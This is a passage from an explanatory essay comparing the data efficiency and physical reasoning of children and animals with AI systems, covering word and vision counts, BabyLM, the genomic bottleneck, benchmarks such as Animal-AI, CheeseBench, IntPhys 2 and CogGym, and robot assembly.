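- Someone who pushes a drawer shut with their fingers curled over its top edge will trap them. Pushing with a flat hand avoids this.
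- The closer you get to an open doorway, the more of the next room you can see.

A child sees more of the next room as she gets closer to the doorway, which follows from ordinary geometry. If the doorway is 80 centimetres wide, she sees an 11-degree slice of the room from four metres away and a 44-degree slice from one metre away. Toddlers know nothing about angles, but Sloman thought that they have some way of grasping such relations, and that Greek geometers built on the same ability.

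The string's effect can also be stated exactly. If the string has length L and does not stretch or break, the hand holding one end is always within L of the toy at the other. So once the hand is more than L from where the toy started, the toy must have moved. This theorem is about an ideal string, just as Euclid's theorems are about ideal lines. Real strings stretch a little, and a heavy rope can drag a light toy before it is quite straight.

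A learner that only keeps count can become very confident about strings without reaching this point. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that someone who has seen a thing happen n times without exception should expect it next time with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 98 pulls, that probability is 99%, and no number of pulls makes it 100%. Sloman also objects that the count gives no reason why the string behaves this way, so the learner cannot tell whether to expect the same of a chain or a dressing-gown cord. A child who understands the reason can apply it to both, and can also see why elastic is different.

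It is much less certain that toddlers see any of this. Sloman relied on watching individual children, and a child who always takes up the slack first may have a strong habit. There is also evidence that young children are poor judges of what is impossible. Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey (2007) found that four-year-olds often said that unlikely events, such as finding an alligator under the bed, could not happen. Children might still reason correctly about strings even if they misjudge questions about alligators. A good test would replace the string with elastic or a stick and see whether toddlers change what they do before they have practised with the new object.

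### How many words a child hears

Data efficiency is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of experience. For language, the experience is fairly easy to count. Day-long recordings of American families by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) suggest that a young child hears about 12,300 words a day from adults. At that rate,

12,300 × 365 = 4.5 million words a year

which makes about 22 million words by the age of five and 58 million by thirteen. Families differ by a factor of several, and older children also read. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately exaggerated upper limit by assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. Over four years this comes to 105 million words, and the essay suggests that the true number is at least ten times smaller.

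Companies often keep secret how much text they train their newest models on, but Alibaba reported that it trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words.

| | Words | Compared with a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child of five | 22 million | 1 |
| Child of thirteen | 58 million | 2.6 times |
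| Chinchilla, a 2022 model | 1.4 trillion | about 60,000 times |
| Qwen3 | about 27 trillion | about 1.2 million times |

The figure for Chinchilla comes from BabyLM (2026), a research competition that tests how well a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because Qwen3 can write in over a hundred languages and answer questions about law and chemistry, which no five-year-old can do. The amount of text its developers used therefore doesn't show how much a model would need to learn what a child learns. The comparison is also incomplete, because children don't learn only from words.

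### How much a child sees

LeCun has often argued that children actually receive more data than language models do, through their eyes. In lecture slides at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, and that the two optic nerves contain 2 million fibres carrying about 10 bytes a second each. So the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

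A language model of the time was trained on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child's total is 58 times as large, which LeCun rounded to 50. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from an interview earlier that month, has the same rate of 20 megabytes a second.

LeCun's figures have since changed a great deal. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second and that a big model's training text is about 10^14 bytes.

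| | Rate | Child's total in four years | Training text | Child compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 20 MB a second | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 58 times |
| Later version | 1 MB a second | 5.8 × 10^13 bytes | 10^14 bytes | 0.6 times |

The estimated rate fell to a twentieth and the amount of text grew fivefold, which together cut the child's advantage by a factor of 100 and eliminated it. In 2026 he told an audience in Paris that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the largest models have read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The lower rate is closer to the findings of Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006), who recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) a second.

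Much of this visual input is repetitive, because the two eyes see nearly the same scene and a room looks much the same from one second to the next. A compressed video call uses about one megabit a second. At that rate, four years of waking life come to about 7 × 10^12 bytes, a fourteenth of the size of the text. But text is repetitive too, and the best compression programs shrink it about eightfold, to about 12 × 10^12 bytes. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that the two amounts are similar after compression.

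LeCun grants that video is redundant, but he thinks it still contains a great deal about how the world works that text leaves out. That is plausible, since hardly anyone writes down what happens to a cup when you let go of it. But this argument is about the kind of data children receive, and the number of bytes does not support it.

Blind children are a more serious problem for the calculation. They receive almost nothing through the 2 million fibres that LeCun counted, yet they learn to talk and learn about space. In 1981, Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Spelke described Kelli, a girl of two and a half who had been blind from birth. They led her from her mother's chair to several places in a room and back again. She could then find her way directly between these places, along paths she had never walked. Blind children can still learn from hearing, touch and the sense of where their limbs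 are, but a young child evidently doesn't need 10^14 bytes of vision to acquire basic competences, including some geometry.

Learning also depends on what the learner does. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements normally by sight, although the others caught up after a few days of moving freely.

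Children get plenty of this kind of practice. Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) found that toddlers at play took an average of 2,368 steps and fell 17 times an hour. Over six hours, that comes to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls a day. LeCun notes in his slides that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, but by then the learner has had about 70,000 waking hours to learn how things move.

### Models trained on a child's share of data

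Researchers can also train a neural network on some of what a child sees and hears, and test what it learns. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University did this in a 2024 paper in *Science*, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, or about 1% of the child's waking life. They trained the network on 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances to associate words and images that occurred together.

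The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four images to choose from. It picked the right one 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a learner can pick up the meanings of some common nouns from one child's experience without built-in knowledge of language. The score fell to 35% when the pictures showed objects against a plain background, unlike those in the video, whereas a two-year-old can recognise a ball in a picture book. The network also received written words, already separated, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

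The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, does the same for language alone. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports how 32 models did that year.

The BabyLM models did best on grammar. One test consists of pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Some did about as well on this test as a version of Llama with 70 billion adjustable connections, which was trained on far more text. So a model can learn basic English grammar without most of the trillions of words used to train large models.

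The models did not learn other abilities from so little data. On a test of elementary knowledge about the world, they scored between about 50% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Their past tenses for invented verbs such as "veed" did not get closer to the ones people prefer during the first 10 to 50 million words. Children can form such past tenses by about the age of five, after perhaps 22 million words. Charpentier and colleagues also found that models of this size could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions. Earlier research suggests that the necessary mechanisms form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

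The best average on the language tasks was 58.3 with 10 million words of text and 63.0 with 100 million, a smaller gain than one might expect from ten times as much text. In the 100-million-word category, no new entry had a better overall average than the previous year's winning design, which suggests that progress has slowed at this scale.

Training on pictures has not helped so far. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the organisers dropped the category for models that also learn from images because few people entered and nobody beat the organisers' models. This is weak evidence against LeCun, since captioned photographs provide much less than a child experiences by living in a house. The organisers also dropped the category for learning from another model's feedback, though entrants may still use both images and feedback.

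The 2026 competition added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. One entry averaged about 46 points, compared with 39 for the best model the organisers supplied. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) extended the idea to a separate competition for Chinese.

BabyLM's training text is only partly what a child would hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the first edition's text was plausible for a child. In the 2026 version, about 28 million of the 100 million words are speech to children, and 15 million come from a simplified Wikipedia. The models may also go through the text ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. One purpose of the competition, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes, is to find cheaper ways to train models, so a winning design may have little to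 do with how babies learn.

### Born able or born helpless

A chick can walk and peck within hours of hatching, and a foal can run on its first day. Biologists call such species precocial. Crows, cats and people are altricial, meaning they are born helpless, and they learn much of what they need while their parents feed them.

Sloman and Chappell (2005), in *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*, used this contrast to reconsider an old dispute about whether a robot needs any knowledge when it is first switched on, or only a powerful way of learning. The foal shows that evolution can supply a complicated skill almost ready-made. But crows and people spend years being helpless, which suggests that this is not always the best solution. Inherited skills work well if a young animal will face the same problems as its ancestors, but an animal that grows up among unfamiliar tools, buildings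 or languages needs skills its ancestors could not have passed on.

Most species have some of each. A human newborn, for example, can suck without lessons. In *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems* (2007), Chappell and Sloman therefore classify competences instead of species. Inheritance largely fixes pre-configured competences, while meta-configured ones develop when inherited ways of learning meet a particular environment. Each new competence then changes what the animal can learn next. A child who can stack cups, for instance, can notice which cups fit inside which. Chappell and Sloman propose an architecture that grows itself in this way instead of only making minor adjustments within a fixed design.

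In most neural networks, training does not change the layers that engineers chose, but it can change how the network learns. During training, a large language model develops the ability to learn from examples in an instruction, and this ability changes what the model can do next.

### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals rely on inherited abilities much more than AI researchers assume, and that these abilities have to pass through a narrow channel. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries at most two bits:

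3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes

A human brain has about 10^11 nerve cells and at least 10^14 connections. To say which cell a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is slightly more than 10^11. A complete wiring diagram therefore requires

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

which is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it had nothing else to specify. The limit does not apply to every animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections. At nine bits each, its wiring takes 63,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

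So the human genome must contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which neighbours, rather than a list of connections. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. He suggests the bottleneck may be useful, because a short rule has to capture something general. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the idea on small artificial networks. They compressed the connections by several orders of magnitude, and networks rebuilt from the compressed rules could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any training.

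The genome is too small to list every piece of knowledge separately, but that does not settle how much a baby knows at birth. A short rule can produce a large, intricate structure, so an expectation that solid objects block each other might take up very little of the genome. Babies might equally lack this expectation at birth and develop it from a few months of looking at things.

### Does evolution count as training?

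If it does, a child's data efficiency is much less impressive. The 22 million words would be only the last stage of a training process that began hundreds of millions of years ago. They would be more like the few examples someone gives a trained language model than like the text used to train it.

A child inherits at most 750 megabytes of information through its genome, and probably far less than that concerns the brain. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that natural selection had added about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, to the genome of higher animals since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, although later work suggests that sexual reproduction lets selection act faster. Even the full 750 megabytes is less than a hundred-thousandth of the training text in LeCun's later estimate, so a child does not inherit anything like a stored record of its ancestors' experience.

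The other quantity is the amount of search it took to find those megabytes. It was enormous, because countless animals lived and died while selection kept the genes that worked slightly better. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed to repeat the process is a measure of this search. An engineer would have no hope of finding the rules by searching as blindly, but if she already knew the right few megabytes, she would need hardly any of that computation to write them down. A machine might still need years of experience to develop under those rules.

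Language models also have an inheritance, because people with evolved brains wrote their training text, which contains facts and methods that took many generations to discover. One sentence in that text can give a model the fact that a slack string does not pull, which every toddler has to learn by handling a string.

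## AI systems on tests made for animals and children

A language model that has read about slack strings may still be unable to use what it read when it has to pull an object towards it. To test how well AI systems use such knowledge, researchers have turned experiments on animals and children into computer games, text mazes, videos and puzzles. These tests all take place on a screen, so they leave out the physical skills that are part of human-level AI, such as gripping and balancing. The scores also go out of date quickly, so a failure in 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

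### A game built from animal experiments

Animal-AI is a 3D game that Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Animal-AI Environment*. The player is a ball in a fenced square arena 40 times as wide as itself. Researchers can rebuild many classic animal experiments by adding walls, ramps, tunnels, pushable boxes and coloured balls that stand for food.

One task tests object permanence. In the version that Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe in a later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, the player starts frozen in front of a blue wall and receives an image of what is ahead. A green ball of food drops out of sight behind the wall. When the game releases the player, the image no longer contains anything green. The player can move or turn at each step. To get the food, it has to go round the wall until it sees the ball again, and then touch it.

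The score starts at zero and falls by 1/t at each step, where t is the number of steps allowed. Suppose the green ball is worth 1 point and the limit is 500 steps. A player that reaches the ball after 150 steps ends with

1 − 150/500 = 0.7 points

and the researchers decide what score counts as a pass. A pass on this task alone does not show object permanence, because a player with a habit of looking behind every wall would also find the food. A task with two walls, and time to look behind only one, would expose the habit.

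In 2019, developers entered 61 AI systems in a competition based on the game. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The developers knew which objects the arena could contain, but the organisers kept the 300 tasks secret. The winner, Trrrrr, sought out ramps because its developers had rewarded it for moving upwards.

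In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) then compared 30 of the AI systems with 52 children aged six to ten, who played 40 of the tasks at home. They left out AI systems that could not manage the simplest tasks. On average the children got 61% of the available points and the AI systems got 34%. The two groups did about equally well at fetching visible food and choosing between foods. The children did much better at detours and hidden food, and both groups did badly when they had to use tools. The children had twice as much time for each task, to allow for their slower reactions. Every task was solved by at least six children, so none was impossible.

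Some of the tasks differed only in ways that should not matter, like Sloman's ladder scenes. The AI systems' scores changed sharply when the researchers gave the walls and floor odd colours in a simple food-fetching task. Their scores also changed when the food and the player started in different places in a Y-shaped maze. The children coped with such changes. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues suspect that the AI systems had learned shortcuts that worked only in familiar-looking arenas. In Sloman's terms, the systems could succeed on particular tasks without having the competence.

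A later paper, *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared children with AI systems, including Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model to predict what will happen next. The children did well on all the tasks, while the AI systems had mixed results.

### Language models in the same arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three language models that can also process images. The models steered by writing commands, such as one to turn 90 degrees right. They passed some of the easiest tasks but hardly any of the difficult ones, and the children did better at every level of difficulty.

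It is hard to tell how much of this was poor physical reasoning and how much was clumsy steering. The models received a new image only after a command had finished, so a model that turned all the way round could miss food that lay to one side. They often narrowly missed the food and had to turn back. They could also write at most 30 sets of commands per task, whereas the children could adjust their course at every step. Showing the models an example of a successful game made no clear difference overall.

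### Rats, mice and text mazes

Newer language models have done better on experiments designed for rodents. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine of these experiments into small maps made of keyboard characters. The model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay where it is. It is not told the goal and has to infer it from the rewards. It can also write itself notes of up to 500 characters.

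| | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rats and mice (approximate) | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best downloadable model tested | 68.0% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| A simple reward learner | 31.2% |

This does not mean that Claude navigates better than a rat, because the rodents never took these tests. Bugaud estimated their scores from published experiments in real mazes, where the animals had usually had several training sessions. The models' scores are also inflated, because each map came in three styles and only the model's best style for each task counted.

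The text version of the Morris water maze is even easier than it seems. In the original, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and on later trials it has to remember where the platform is. The text version shows the platform as a symbol on the map, and a program that looked for the symbol and worked out the shortest route succeeded every time. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence of spatial memory.

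The radial arm maze, a more informative test, has eight arms, four with food, and the animal has to collect all the food without revisiting arms. The best downloadable model succeeded 10% of the time, compared with about 70% for rodents, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time. Taking notes probably helped, since a model can write down which arms it has visited and a mouse can't. Still, the difference between the two models shows that a gap between models and rodents can close quickly.

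Bugaud's simple reward learner keeps a table of how rewarding each action has been, much like Lind's simulated ravens. It scored 0% on the spatial mazes but 100% in the shuttle box, where a signal warns the animal to move to the other side before something unpleasant happens. Rats learn this task in about five sessions. Most of the leading language models scored only 10 to 40% on it, perhaps because they were too cautious.

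### How a video model can be "surprised"

An AI system that only watches a video cannot fail because it steers badly. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested a video model, V-JEPA, much as psychologists test babies.

V-JEPA consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a stretch of video into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The predictor takes the representation of a video with parts missing and predicts the representation of the missing parts. Training improves the predictions without anyone supplying a definition of an object or the rule that things fall.

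After training V-JEPA, the researchers play a new video and have the model predict a representation of the next few frames from the earlier ones. The "surprise" is the distance between this prediction and the representation that the encoder produces from the actual frames. For example, if a ball rolls behind a screen and a representation has only three numbers, V-JEPA might predict (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) for the moment when the ball should come out.

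| | Actual representation | Differences | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball comes out | (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The ball has vanished | (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0 + 0.1 | 0.9 |

The researchers use pairs of videos that are the same except for one impossible event. V-JEPA gets a pair right if the impossible video produces more surprise, so guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

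On IntPhys, a test with simple animated scenes, V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right. It got 66% on the GRASP test and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

Garrido and colleagues think V-JEPA did well because it predicts representations rather than pixels. A model that predicts pixels has to predict even unpredictable details, such as how every leaf in the background will flicker. V-JEPA's encoder can leave such details out and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a ball. A version trained on only 128 hours of video, about twelve days of a small child's waking life, still did better than chance on IntPhys.

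The researchers conclude that a system can acquire expectations about objects without built-in core knowledge. Their result is good evidence that such expectations don't have to be innate, but it does not show how babies acquire theirs. On GRASP, however, V-JEPA was no better than untrained networks at detecting when solid objects passed through each other, something four-month-old babies seem to notice. Also, a large prediction error, like a baby's long look, does not show that the expectation is useful for accomplishing a task.

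### A harder test of the same kind

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made the scenes more realistic, with shadows, detailed backgrounds and sometimes a moving camera. Their videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it:

| | The ball changes course | The ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| **With the obstacle** | Possible | Impossible |
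| **Without the obstacle** | Impossible | Possible |

A model can't get all four right by treating straight paths as normal or obstacles as suspicious. It has to combine the two facts. The old test also used sets of four, but on the new one the scores fell almost to chance:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
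| People | not in this comparison | 96.4% |

Even these scores are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. A model that only guessed would score roughly 53% this way. For the human score, they took the majority vote of three people.

V-JEPA had never trained on the easy scenes, so it can't have simply memorised them. One likely problem is that its memory is too short. These video models usually process 16 to 32 frames at a time, and the new videos hide objects for longer than that. If the ball disappeared before the first of those frames, the model has no information from which to predict its return. In that case engineers need to give the model a longer memory, which may be easier than teaching it physics. The figures are from 2025 and don't cover any model released in 2026.

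### Puzzles for three-year-olds

Alison Gopnik, who ran the blicket experiments, also helped design KiVA, a set of visual analogies simple enough for children aged three to five. A child might see one toy turn into two, and then choose what the same change would do to a different toy. Researchers ask separately what changed, how it changed and what would happen to the new object, so they can see which step goes wrong. The first results, from 2024, included the models GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5. The models could often tell that the number or colour had changed, but had trouble saying how, and more trouble applying the same change to a new object. Children did better at all three steps. The models did better with colour and size than with number, rotation and reflection.

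BabyVision is a newer collection of 388 visual puzzles on which knowledge from books helps little. Some involve following a line through a tangle, spotting a small difference between two patterns or counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that, in a comparison with 80 children, most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old. In early 2026, the best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, solved about half of the puzzles, while adults solved 94%.

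The models may have failed because these puzzles are hard to put into words. In one example in The Decoder, the model described a shape in words and lost its exact outline, whereas a child can keep looking at the shape. If this is the cause, a model that can draw or go back to the image while it works might do much better without understanding objects any better. A gap measured in early 2026 may have closed by the end of the year.

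### CogGym and human judgment

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison so far, and it compares AI models with people in general, not just with children. It brings together 258 experiments from 100 papers on everyday reasoning. Participants judged, for example, what caused an accident, who was to blame, what somebody wanted or how objects would move. The questions came as text, images or videos. The researchers gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times each, with the same instructions and answer options that people had received.

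CogGym scores a model by how closely its answers follow people's answers, rather than against an answer key. The score, R², is the square of the correlation, across questions, between the average human answer and the model's average answer. It is 1 if the model's answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

R² measures whether a model responds to the same differences between questions as people do, so it can be high even when the model's answers differ from people's. Suppose people's average ratings on four questions are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model answers 50, 60, 70 and 80. The R² is 1, although the model's first answer is 30 points too high.

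People do not agree perfectly with each other either, so the researchers needed a human score for comparison. They split the participants of each experiment into two random halves, calculated the correlation r between the halves' average answers, and repeated this 100 times. The averages of half a group are less precise than those of the whole group, so they corrected the result with the formula

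r(whole group) = 2r / (1 + r)

If the two halves correlate at 0.93, this gives 1.86/1.93 = 0.964, and squaring it gives an R² of 0.93. That is roughly the expected score for a second group of people of the same size.

| | Best model, all experiments | Best model, where human agreement could be estimated | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

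The middle column gives the fairer comparison with people, because it covers nearly the same experiments as the human figures. The difference is large for video. The paper's summary compares 0.43 for the best model with 0.92 for people, but on the experiments where human agreement could be estimated, the best model reached only 0.23. Only Google's and Alibaba's models took the video tests, so another company's model might have done better.

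The human scores may be somewhat too high. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments, and in three of them it matched the original participants better than the new participants did.

### Slower progress than in mathematics

Larger and newer models generally match people better, but progress has been uneven. On text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.52 and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.51. On images, GPT-4o scored 0.30 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.47. Google's models improved on video, from 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over the same two years, scores on well-known mathematics and coding tests rose much more steeply and nearly reached the maximum.

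Most of the improvement seems to come from model size. Among models that anyone can download, larger ones matched people better on text, images and video. Once the researchers took size into account, newer models were no better on text or images and only slightly better on video.

Wu and colleagues suggest that models improved faster at mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. A company can generate millions of problems and reward the model for each correct solution. Nobody can do this for a question such as how much blame a careless driver deserves. Physical questions often have a correct answer, but the model first has to extract the relevant facts from a picture.

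The comparison supports Sloman's view that a system can succeed in formal subjects and still be weak in everyday ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. But the slopes of the two curves can't be compared directly, because one shows the share of correct answers and the other shows agreement.

### Agreement is not correctness

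In one CogGym question, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51, and participants estimate how likely various prices are. People gave $51 about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave $51 100%. The model's answer differed from people's, but it would be odd to say that it had failed to understand the sentence.

In another question, participants judge whether a program that has produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35 is likely to produce 41. Again, neither answer is clearly wrong. Only 18% of people thought 41 was likely, while the three models whose answers the paper shows answered yes every time because all the numbers are odd.

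In other disagreements with people, the AI systems are plainly wrong. One picture shows an object covered with a cloth, and participants choose which of two uncovered objects, a bicycle or a table, is underneath. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose the bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose the table in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Gemini's explanation, that the cloth showed a flat surface with four legs, described the cloth's outline, whereas people apparently imagined how a cloth would hang over each object.

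Wu and colleagues do not think the models score low because they reason better than people. In the 11 experiments that report how often people were right, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Gemini also matched people better where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This is reasonable evidence, but it covers only 11 of 258 experiments. A model can get a low R² by being wrong, by being right where people are wrong, or by differing on a matter of opinion, and R² alone does not separate these cases.

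### When the test is in the training data

Unlike most children who take part in an experiment, a language model may have already read hundreds of papers about it. Mitchell's Yale Review essay gives an example from programming, where GPT-4 did extremely well on problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models remembered the experiments from training by showing them the materials of 175 CogGym experiments and asking for the titles of the papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 17% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 3%. The models' answers did not match people's significantly better on the experiments they recognised, so memory probably does not explain much of their scores. But a model can also benefit from having seen a study in training without being able to name it.

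General knowledge about experiments may also help a model. The instructions in CheeseBench tell the model that it is in a behavioural experiment and should form and test hypotheses. The model has already learned from its training text what usually happens in such experiments, for example that there is food at the end of a maze arm, while a mouse has to find this out during the experiment.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends keeping test items private, testing each ability in several formats, and giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI system.

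### When the interface decides the score

An AI system may have an ability and still do poorly because of how it was tested. Bugaud changed only the settings for one small model in CheeseBench, such as how many past moves it was shown and how many moves it had to choose at once, and its average success rate ranged from 20% to 57%. The samples were small, but this range is wider than the difference between the scores of the best downloadable model and Claude Opus 4.7.

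A change in the instructions can have a similar effect. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), adults and language models played a game in which an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to check. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round with the ordinary instructions. When it first had to predict what the employer would do, it averaged 27.8, about the same as people. Testing it only with the ordinary instructions would have suggested that it could not play at a human level. But extra reasoning does not always help. In CheeseBench, asking the small model to reason step by step reduced its success rate from 47% to 32%.

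Animals and children can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability it is meant to measure. Early experiments suggested that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, but later researchers blamed the design of the experiments. In the Animal-AI game, children's results were related to their experience with joystick-controlled video games. A six-year-old who steers badly can appear not to understand detours.

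### Borrowing controls from psychologists

The opposite error is to credit a system with an ability when it succeeded for some other reason. Mitchell describes a neural network that could tell harmless skin marks from cancerous ones in photographs. The network partly relied on rulers, which doctors had more often placed next to the cancerous marks.

Psychologists have known about this kind of mistake since Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic around 1904, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could answer only when he saw somebody who knew the answer, and that he stopped tapping when that person unconsciously moved.

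A control experiment removes the suspected shortcut and leaves the rest of the task alone, as Pfungst did when he blocked the horse's view. Researchers who study infants and animals spend years learning to design such controls, and Mitchell advises AI researchers to learn from them. She thinks AI researchers have not yet generally adopted their methods. Researchers at Apple ran a similar test on arithmetic problems by adding a useless detail, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. The models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse, although the detail did not change the correct answer.

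People should take the control tests too. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues mention an experiment in which adults had to get a reward out of a tube with a trap. Some avoided the trap even when it was on top of the tube, where nothing could fall into it. A researcher who had tested only crows or computers, and saw them make this mistake, might have concluded that they did not understand gravity.

AI researchers can also check their tests in a way that psychologists can't, by building players whose abilities they already know. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, made 30 artificial players for hidden-food tasks in Animal-AI. Some could keep track of hidden objects but had one serious weakness, comparable to poor eyesight in an animal. Others, called "Fraudsters", behaved in sophisticated ways that only looked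 like object permanence. A good test has to fail the Fraudsters and pass the players that can keep track of the food but have trouble reaching it.

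## Robots on physical work that children and animals manage

Researchers who test AI in computer games try to separate what a player understands from how well it steers. A child or robot building with a construction set has to understand the task and control their movements at the same time. Sloman's toy crane is therefore a good test of physical competence. A robot sees a picture of the crane and has to build it from Meccano parts, which are metal strips, plates and wheels with holes, joined with small nuts and bolts.

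With only the picture and a box of parts, the robot would have to:

1. work out from the picture which parts the crane contains and how they connect, including parts that are out of sight
2. find each part in the box
3. choose an order, so that no strip blocks a bolt that still has to go in
4. hold two strips so that their holes line up
5. push a bolt through and turn a nut onto it, largely by touch
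6. notice a wrong or loose part, and take the crane apart far enough to fix it.

As of late 2026, robots can find parts and plan the order of steps fairly well, and in some tests they can fit one part onto another. They are much less reliable at delicate work by touch and at correcting their own mistakes. The evidence covers these abilities separately, in different robots.

Robots could assemble things long before 2012. In his slides for the Computer Conservation Society, Sloman recalled Freddy, a robot in Edinburgh that researchers taught to assemble a toy wooden car in the early 1970s. In 2018, engineers in Singapore used two industrial arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair, with force sensors to help slide pins into holes. But the engineers had programmed the order of assembly. Sloman wanted a robot that could work out the order from the picture. If it were really competent, it could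 also build a different crane from a different picture.

### From demonstrations to movements

Many robots now learn by imitation. They use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Google announced an influential early one, RT-2, in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions directly (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*).

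A newer example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence. People demonstrate a task, such as folding a shirt, by controlling the robot's arms remotely. The robot records its camera images, its joint positions and the movements the person commands. π0.7 starts as an ordinary model for images and text, so it already has some information about shirts. It is then trained to predict the recorded movements from the images, joint positions and instruction.

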